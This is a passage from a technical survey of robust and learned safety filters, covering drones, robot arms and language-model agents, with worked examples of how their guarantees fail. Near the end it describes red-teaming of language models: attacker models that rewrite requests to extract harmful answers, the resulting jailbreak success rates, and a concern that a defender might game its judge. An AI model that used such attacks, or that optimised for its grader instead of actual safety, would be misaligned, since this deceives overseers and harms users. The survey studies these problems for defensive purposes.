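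Fitting both windows together gives 3.21, so the errors mostly cancel when the wind is unrelated to the state. A wind that depends on the state causes a lasting error. If d = 0.5x, every window gives 3.71, no matter how many the designer records, because the data are identical to those from a system with a = 1.5 and no wind.

To reconstruct the wind from the drone's motion, the designer would have to subtract the effect of f, which is unknown. The designer could instead measure the wind with a separate sensor or generate a known disturbance in a laboratory. Johnson and colleagues also need the disturbance signal d, because it enters the update rule of their identifier.

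Vu and Doan do not measure the disturbance. Their game has a third player, an attacker who adds a false signal to the motor commands after the controller has computed them. In the fit, they assume that the attacker and the disturbance follow the current learned worst-case rules, and in the analysis they treat any departure from those rules as a bounded error. This is the same kind of error as ignoring the wind in the scalar example, and it can be large even when its bound is known.

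The theorem lets the designer choose a deadline by which the state and the weights enter a bounded set. The weights become exact only if the basis fits V perfectly and the attack and disturbance match the learned worst case. The simulation did not test a persistent disturbance, because the attack and disturbance both decayed exponentially, to less than a tenth of their initial strength after 10 seconds. With a deadline of 10 seconds, the arm came within 0.04 of its target from all five starting states. With a deadline of 2.2 seconds, it was slightly late from the farthest starting state, and one motor ran close to its limit.

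The main theorem assumes that g and k are known, although the paper's title calls the approach fully data-driven. For a robot arm, g contains the inverse of the mass matrix, so knowing g means knowing how the arm's mass is distributed.

### A first controller and a bounded region

Policy iteration also needs initial rules under which the cost is finite. If the designer of the scalar system starts with μ = −0.5x, which is too weak to stabilise it, the fit still gives p = −1.25, and the updated rule u = 1.25x pushes the state away from zero. To avoid this, the designer has to know something about a before learning begins.

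Vu and Doan acknowledge the circularity and propose fitting a linear model to functions of the measured state, then designing the first controller from that model. The controller is provably stabilising only if the model's error is below a known bound, so part of the modelling problem remains.

The proofs also assume that V is smooth enough and that the basis approximates it with bounded error on a bounded region, so the state has to stay in that region while the weights are still wrong. If thrust is limited to 1 in the scalar system, a gust or a probing signal that pushes x past 1 ends the experiment, even if the weights later become accurate.

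### Bounded errors do not give an attenuation level

The usual theorem in this field is that the state and the weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded, meaning that they eventually enter some bounded set and stay there. Johnson and colleagues prove this for the state, and Shangguan and colleagues prove it for both. Vu and Doan also bound the time this takes. Uniform ultimate boundedness rules out runaway behaviour during learning, but it doesn't establish that the learned controller has a gain of at most γ.

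In the scalar example, suppose a theorem guarantees that p ends up within 1 of the exact solution, 4.449, so that p could be 3.45. The system under u = −3.45x is stable, but its gain is 1.47, above the 1.414 the designer asked for. The error in p would have to stay below about 0.72 to keep the gain within that limit. The general theorems give bounds that depend on the unknown quality of the basis, and the papers do not show that these bounds are small enough.

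Proving an attenuation level for the learned controller requires showing that some storage function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, which contains the term V_x f, at every state. A designer can use the integral identity to test the inequality, but only for the states and disturbances in the recorded flights. The designer can therefore learn a controller without bounding f, but still needs some bound on it to certify the controller.

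### Charging the controller for model error

Li, Nagamune and colleagues, in *Robust Approximate Dynamic Programming for Nonlinear Systems*, a paper accepted in 2023, offer a reply to this problem. They keep an approximate model f and write the true drift as f + Eδ, where E(x) is known and δ(x) is an unknown error of size at most m(x). Earlier learning methods mostly handled either model error or disturbances. Li and colleagues handle both by adding a cost to the HJI equation that is at least as large as V_x Eδ for every allowed error. With the factor of ½ used here, the cost is

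½m²/λ² + ½λ²|EᵀV_xᵀ|²,

for any λ > 0. They prove that if the enlarged equation has a smooth solution V ≥ 0, the resulting controller has a gain of at most γ for every allowed error. They also assume that the output reveals whether the state is at rest, which makes the system stable without a disturbance. This is a proved attenuation level, which the boundedness theorems lack.

The choice of λ strongly affects p and can leave the equation without a solution. Suppose a lies within 0.5 of 1 in the scalar system, so that E = 1 and m = 0.5|x|, and keep γ² = 2. With λ² = 0.25, the equation gives p = 8.90. With λ² = 0.079, it gives p = 6.32, the same value as when the adversary chooses a directly. With λ = 1, the value Li and colleagues use in their algorithm, the equation has no solution, although a suitable controller exists. A designer can avoid this by rescaling E and m, which has the same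 effect as changing λ.

The attenuation proof applies to the exact solution. Li and colleagues prove only that the weights their algorithm learns are ultimately bounded. The algorithm also needs the formula for the approximate model, so their approach addresses model error but still requires a model.

They tested it on a mass attached to a spring and damper, whose stiffness and damping could each be off by 50 per cent. After 10 seconds of learning, the weights matched the exact solution to better than one part in a million. Across 81 combinations of parameters, the controller had the lowest measured attenuation ratios of the four methods compared, although under white noise it performed about as well as an established method based on linear matrix inequalities. It also did better than an earlier learning method on two nonlinear systems with two and three states. In the three-state system,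 the advantage disappeared without the extra cost, which is good evidence that the gain came from the cost and not from reusing stored data.

The measured ratios come from sinusoidal and white-noise disturbances, so they are lower bounds on the true gain. The tests also provide little evidence that learning can begin without a stabilising controller, which is another advertised benefit. A term in the learning rule is meant to correct the weights whenever the system starts to become unstable. But the spring system is stable without control, and so is the three-state system near its rest point. In the remaining example, learning started from weights that already solved the HJI equation without model error.

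## Systems whose state is learned or too large to analyse

Adaptive dynamic programming doesn't need a formula for f, but it still needs a measured state. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets, guided by two cameras, doesn't have one. Nobody can write down a short list of numbers that describes the bag, or a formula for how close it is to spilling. Latent safety filters use trained networks in place of both the list and the formula. With a language model, the difficulty is the size of the state.

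### How a latent safety filter works

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe the standard design. A designer builds it in four steps:

1. Train an encoder that turns each camera image, together with the previous prediction, into a latent state z, often of 512 numbers or more.
2. Train latent dynamics that predict the next latent state z⁺ from z and the robot's action u. Both parts of this world model learn from recordings of the robot at work.
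3. Label the recorded images as failed or safe, and train a classifier on the labels. Its output is the danger g(z), which is positive for a failure and negative otherwise.
4. Train a safety value V by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts. The dynamics network predicts what each action would lead to, so no robot has to spill anything.

With ρ as the discount factor, the last step pushes V towards a solution of

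V(z) = (1 − ρ) g(z) + ρ max{g(z), min over u of E[V(z⁺)]}.

Another network, the safety policy, learns the minimising action. During operation, it overrides the task controller whenever V is too high at the latent state predicted to follow the next action.

This is the discounted recursion for the safety value, with the maximum over disturbances replaced by E, an average over the world model's random predictions. Suppose g is −1 until a crash and 1 afterwards, and even the best action carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash at each of the next six steps. Without discounting, V = 1 − 2 × 0.9⁶ = −0.06. A filter with its limit at zero would accept this state, although the chance of a crash is 47 per cent and the worst-case value is 1. Some world models predict only one next state, and V then accounts for no disturbances. So V is not a security level against disturbances, even if the world model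 is perfect and the training exact. To obtain one, a designer would have to restore the maximum and decide which disturbances to allow, in a space whose coordinates have no physical meaning.

The encoder adds another gap because it can map different true states, such as an intact bag and one with a hidden tear, to the same latent state. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) point out in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that V need not reflect the worst of these true states.

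### Margins learned from labels

Labels of "failed" and "safe" are easy to obtain but are a poor measure of danger. For the drone approaching a wall at p = 1, g = p gave the safety value p + v²/0.8, which rises steadily as the drone gets closer or faster. A perfect classifier would give g = −1 on this side of the wall and g = 1 beyond it, so V would be −1 wherever the drone can still stop and 1 wherever it can't. At v = 0.5, every position up to p = 0.6875 would have the same value, so a filter that limits how fast V may rise wouldn't intervene until the drone had to brake at full strength.

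Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found this problem in existing latent filters. They prove that if g has Lipschitz constant C, the discounted value has a Lipschitz constant of at most

C · max{1, (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρK)}.

The theorem requires ρK < 1, where K is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can magnify the distance between two states. This is a strong restriction, since for ρ = 0.98 K must be below about 1.02. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, which shows that a margin with a gentle slope produces a value with a gentle slope. The claim that a steep margin degrades the value rests on examples like the drone's.

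Their remedy keeps the same labels and adds a training penalty that holds the slope of g near a chosen number along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. In a simulated driving task, the largest jump in g within one time step fell from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier stayed as accurate. A smooth filter changed the task controller's actions 45 per cent less than a switching filter did with the new margin, and 13 per cent less with the old one. This comparison overstates the new margin's benefit, because its switching filter made larger corrections than the old margin's did. The two smooth filters differ by less, with average corrections of 1.1 and 1.3.

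They found a second fault. The imagined rollouts follow the safety policy, which may never lift the bag, so the learned value is unreliable for the actions that the task controller proposes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training rollouts from a task controller. On a real arm, the unfiltered controller spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of 60 trials. No sweets spilled with either filter, but the switching filter left the bag on the table in 62 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the smooth one.

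Agrawal and colleagues replace the classifier with a graded measure, the similarity between the current latent state and a user-supplied picture of the failure. They use conformal prediction to set a threshold that catches at least a chosen share of failures like those in a calibration set. The filter applies the same threshold to V, assuming that the errors in V are small.

A designer might prefer to describe the failure in words and have a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, label the images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 76 per cent of the time but detected only 56 per cent of the failures. Two models labelled every image safe. Newer models may do better, but a missed failure is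 the dangerous error here, because V is computed from g and so counts any failure missing from g as safe. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filters on true distances from the simulator instead. Even with these distances, a camera-based filter instructed in words only reduced collisions in a grasping task from 76 to 46 per cent of runs, so the margin isn't the only weakness.

### Detecting a wrong world model

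A value function trained in imagined rollouts inherits the errors of the world model. UNISafe, a method by Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy (2025), trains an ensemble of prediction networks to find these errors. It treats a latent state as a failure when the networks disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, so the trained value function steers the robot away from such states, as it would from a spill. Huriot and colleagues object that this can keep a robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe.

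Their own method, ACoFi, checks the value against itself. After each action, the new observation gives an updated estimate of the danger, and ACoFi records by how much this exceeds the earlier estimate. It then demands extra clearance equal to a high quantile of the recorded excesses. The quantile adapts during the run by a rule called adaptive conformal inference:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t).

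Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and the next allowance is the (1 − α_{t+1}) quantile of past errors. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which raises the allowance, and each step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss, whatever produces the errors.

In a simulated driving benchmark, ACoFi had 36 unsafe steps per 1,000, compared with 140 for a fixed threshold. A step counted as unsafe if the learned value was unsafe, whether or not the car collided. The theorem also depends on the learned value, since it bounds how often the next one falls below its predicted level of safety. If V is consistently wrong, the car can hit a wall even though ACoFi satisfies the theorem.

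*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the prediction error directly. Before each step the world model predicts a latent state ẑ, and afterwards the encoder infers a latent state z from the actual image. The distance |z − ẑ| is the observed error. Adaptive conformal inference turns past errors into a radius, up to a cap calibrated in advance. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has no data yet. The ball of that radius around the next prediction is in effect an uncertainty set in latent space. The filter searches it for the latent state with the highest V, and this search corresponds to the adversary's move. If the danger at that state is too high, the safety policy takes over.

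Their first test shows how the other two signals can miss an error. A simulated car learns to avoid obstacles from 1,500 drives recorded from above. In the test, a slippery zone multiplies its speed by 1.5. Every network in UNISafe's ensemble learned from drives without the zone, so they all predict the old speed. If each predicts a movement of 0.05 and the car moves 0.075, the predictions are identical and all wrong by 0.025. The measured disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the scores showed no noticeable difference inside and outside the zone.

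ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the updated value came from the same faulty world model and indicated that the car was getting safer. The observed error rose sharply on entry, so the ball grew, the worst value in it crossed the limit, and the safety policy steered the car away in time. This single drive was chosen to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often each method fails.

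The other experiments provide better evidence on that. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. Cao and Bansal then made the world model worse by changing its time step or feeding it images up to four steps old. Their filter still completed the task most often, and failed much less often than ACoFi or a latent filter without adaptation. UNISafe had even fewer failures and would be the better choice if only avoiding failures mattered, but it often classified the scene as unfamiliar and stalled.

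Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each filter under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. All the filters prevented many of the ordinary failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter prevented most of the failures. With images ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many as the new one. The search roughly doubles the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available at 15 steps per second. The replays did not react to the filter's interventions, so they could not show stalling like that in the simulation.

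### How often, and how badly, the radius fails

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about the radius. Suppose the new run resembles the calibration runs statistically. Then, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT),

where T is the number of steps, and α_traj and α_cal are tolerances used in setting the cap. The settings for the simulated arm were α = 0.2, λ = 0.05, α_traj = 0.1 and α_cal = 0.05. Over 100 steps, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17, or 47 per cent of steps. It falls towards 30 per cent for very long runs. With the settings for the real arm, it falls towards 45 per cent, and holds with a probability of only 75 per cent.

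The theorem counts an error just above the radius and one a hundred times larger as one miss each, and all the misses could come in the half-second before the tomato leaves the pan. The containment condition for uncertainty sets is much stricter, because it requires the true velocity to lie in the set at every step. Because of the cap, the filter also does not account for errors larger than those common in calibration. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's interventions can make a run unlike the calibration runs.

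Even if the ball always contained the next latent state, the filter would account for prediction error in only one step. The search uses the original V, which is computed as if all later predictions were exact. Suppose the state can land 0.1 closer to the wall than predicted at every step, and the safety policy can move it back by only 0.05 per step. The filter allows for the first 0.1, but the state still drifts towards the wall by 0.05 per step after the safety policy takes over. To account for this drift, V would have to come from a game in which the adversary chooses an error at every step.

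The observed error can also be small when the world model is badly wrong. It measures the difference between a prediction and the encoder's output for an image, so it will not reflect a hidden tear in the bag that affects neither.

### Language models as control systems

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights fully determine the probability of each next token, so f is known, but it is too large to analyse. In one of the driving tasks below, the model's input is a text of 370 tokens, each represented by 1,024 numbers, which gives about 379,000 state variables.

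Whether text generation is a game against a disturbance depends on what the designer counts as the state and who else acts. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025) build a safety filter for language-model agents, which take actions such as steering or shopping. Singh, Singh and colleagues (*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, 2026) control the numbers inside the network. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2026) train a model against an opponent that writes harmful prompts.

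| | Pandya and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Text of recent observations and actions | Internal representations of all tokens | The prompt |
| Control | The agent's next output | A push on the first token's representation | The model's response |
| Disturbance | None (average over outcomes) | A bounded error in that push | The attacker's prompt |
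| Guarantee | None, only measured failure rates | A toxicity score stays below its limit by a margin, in an idealised model | A reward model rates every response as safe, if training reaches equilibrium |

Pandya and colleagues note that refusing to act is not always safe, since an agent that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns the safety value and a recovery policy together, using the same recursion as a latent safety filter. It learns from outcomes measured in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget.

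Driving by itself from text descriptions, ReGuard reached the goal in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A version that received the car's true position failed in 13 per cent. ReGuard recognised only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail, so its value is too optimistic. It still did better than a monitor trained to recognise only actions that lead to failure at the next step. Adding a good recovery policy to that monitor hardly helped, because its alarm often came too late for recovery. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o without any special training.

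In another test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. It cut failures from 55 to 25 per cent with an ordinary driver, but only from 68 to 57 per cent with one who listened only to urgent warnings. If we treat the driver as the adversary, the guarantee no longer holds, because the possible disturbances then include a driver who ignores all advice. Pandya and colleagues note that a latent state could stand for several world states, and that treating this ambiguity cautiously would also lead to a minimax value, but they use a single estimate.

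Singh and colleagues come closest to the games of the earlier sections. They idealise the network's layers as continuous time, during which the representation of each token moves along a smooth path. A classifier scores the toxicity of the last token's representation, and the clearance h is the distance of this score below a limit. An earlier filter kept h above zero but let it get arbitrarily close. The new one keeps h above a margin ε with the function B(h) = log(h/(h − ε)), which grows without bound as h falls towards ε, and requires

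dB/dt ≤ −β(B(h) − B(h_c)).

This makes h rise whenever it is below the target clearance h_c. With their settings of ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 must rise at a rate of at least 0.115. The control acts on the first token, so it directly changes the acceleration of h instead of its rate, as thrust does for a drone's position. The resulting condition is linear in the control, and a simple formula gives the smallest correction that meets it.

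A disturbance of size at most δ, added to the control, changes the condition by at most a known multiple of δ. If the filter tightens the condition by that amount, the same guarantee holds for every such disturbance, including one that reacts to the control. But this requires that the control has no size limit, that it is corrected continuously, and that the state stays where the control can still affect the score. The model also leaves out discrete layers and the random choice of tokens, so the guarantee does not apply to any deployed language model.

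The simulation has two tokens, each moving on a circle. The median of the smallest clearance in each run was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier filter, but the control effort was 56 times as large. About 1 per cent of the runs broke the margin even without a disturbance. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the simulation corrects only at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous correction. Under an adversarial disturbance of 0.1, the score crossed the toxicity limit in 18 per cent of runs, down from 55 per cent. They ran this test without the tightening, so it doesn't check the stronger guarantee.

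Liu and colleagues treat safety training as a zero-sum game. One language model plays both the attacker, which rewrites a request to get a harmful answer, and the defender, which responds. A reward model rates the exchange between −1 and 1, and a plain refusal gets 0. Their theorem is that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, every prompt gets a response with a reward of at least 0, which counts as safe. The argument is that a defender that always refuses guarantees 0 against every prompt, and an equilibrium defender in a zero-sum game guarantees at least as much. For a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never uses, this argument guarantees only that the average reward over the defender's random responses is at least 0, so an occasional harmful response is still possible.

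Training the attacker and defender against each other does not reach the equilibrium, but it does improve the defender. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it cut the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests from 74 to 37 per cent, while training the defender on a fixed set of attacks cut it only to 51 per cent. Training both sides also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, but no tactic exceeded 30 per cent when both were trained.

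The training worked less well against a separate attack system that plans over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, a single successful attack puts the security level at 1. The training therefore made attacks succeed less often, which is valuable, but did not improve the worst case.

### What the harm classifier leaves open

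The last two of these methods use a learned classifier to define harm, and neither game lets the adversary choose the classifier's errors. Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.5 and the filter keeps the score below 0.4. If the classifier scores some text 0.2 too low, the text's true toxicity could be almost 0.6 even though every condition of the theorem holds. Singh and colleagues do allow for one such error. Their filter needs a smooth classifier, so a designer may have to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the two scores never differ by more than η, a margin larger than η keeps the original score within its limit. The same calculation would cover the gap between the score and actual harm if there were a known bound on that gap for all texts, but a test set can give only an average or a rate.

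Liu and colleagues were concerned that the defender might learn to score well with the judge instead of becoming safer. When they scored attacks with judges not used in training, success rates still fell, so the improvement is not just an artefact of one classifier. Replacing the training judge with a newer one improved eight of eleven safety measures, which suggests that the quality of the judge limits how good the defender can become. Independent judges can still make the same mistakes, for example if they were all trained on similar labels. An equilibrium would then guarantee nothing about the prompts they all misjudge, however long the two sides had trained.

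Pandya and colleagues measure the outcome instead of using the classifier, so errors in judging harm cannot enter through the labels. This works for collisions and budgets, but it requires a simulator that reports the harm reliably, and they acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one.
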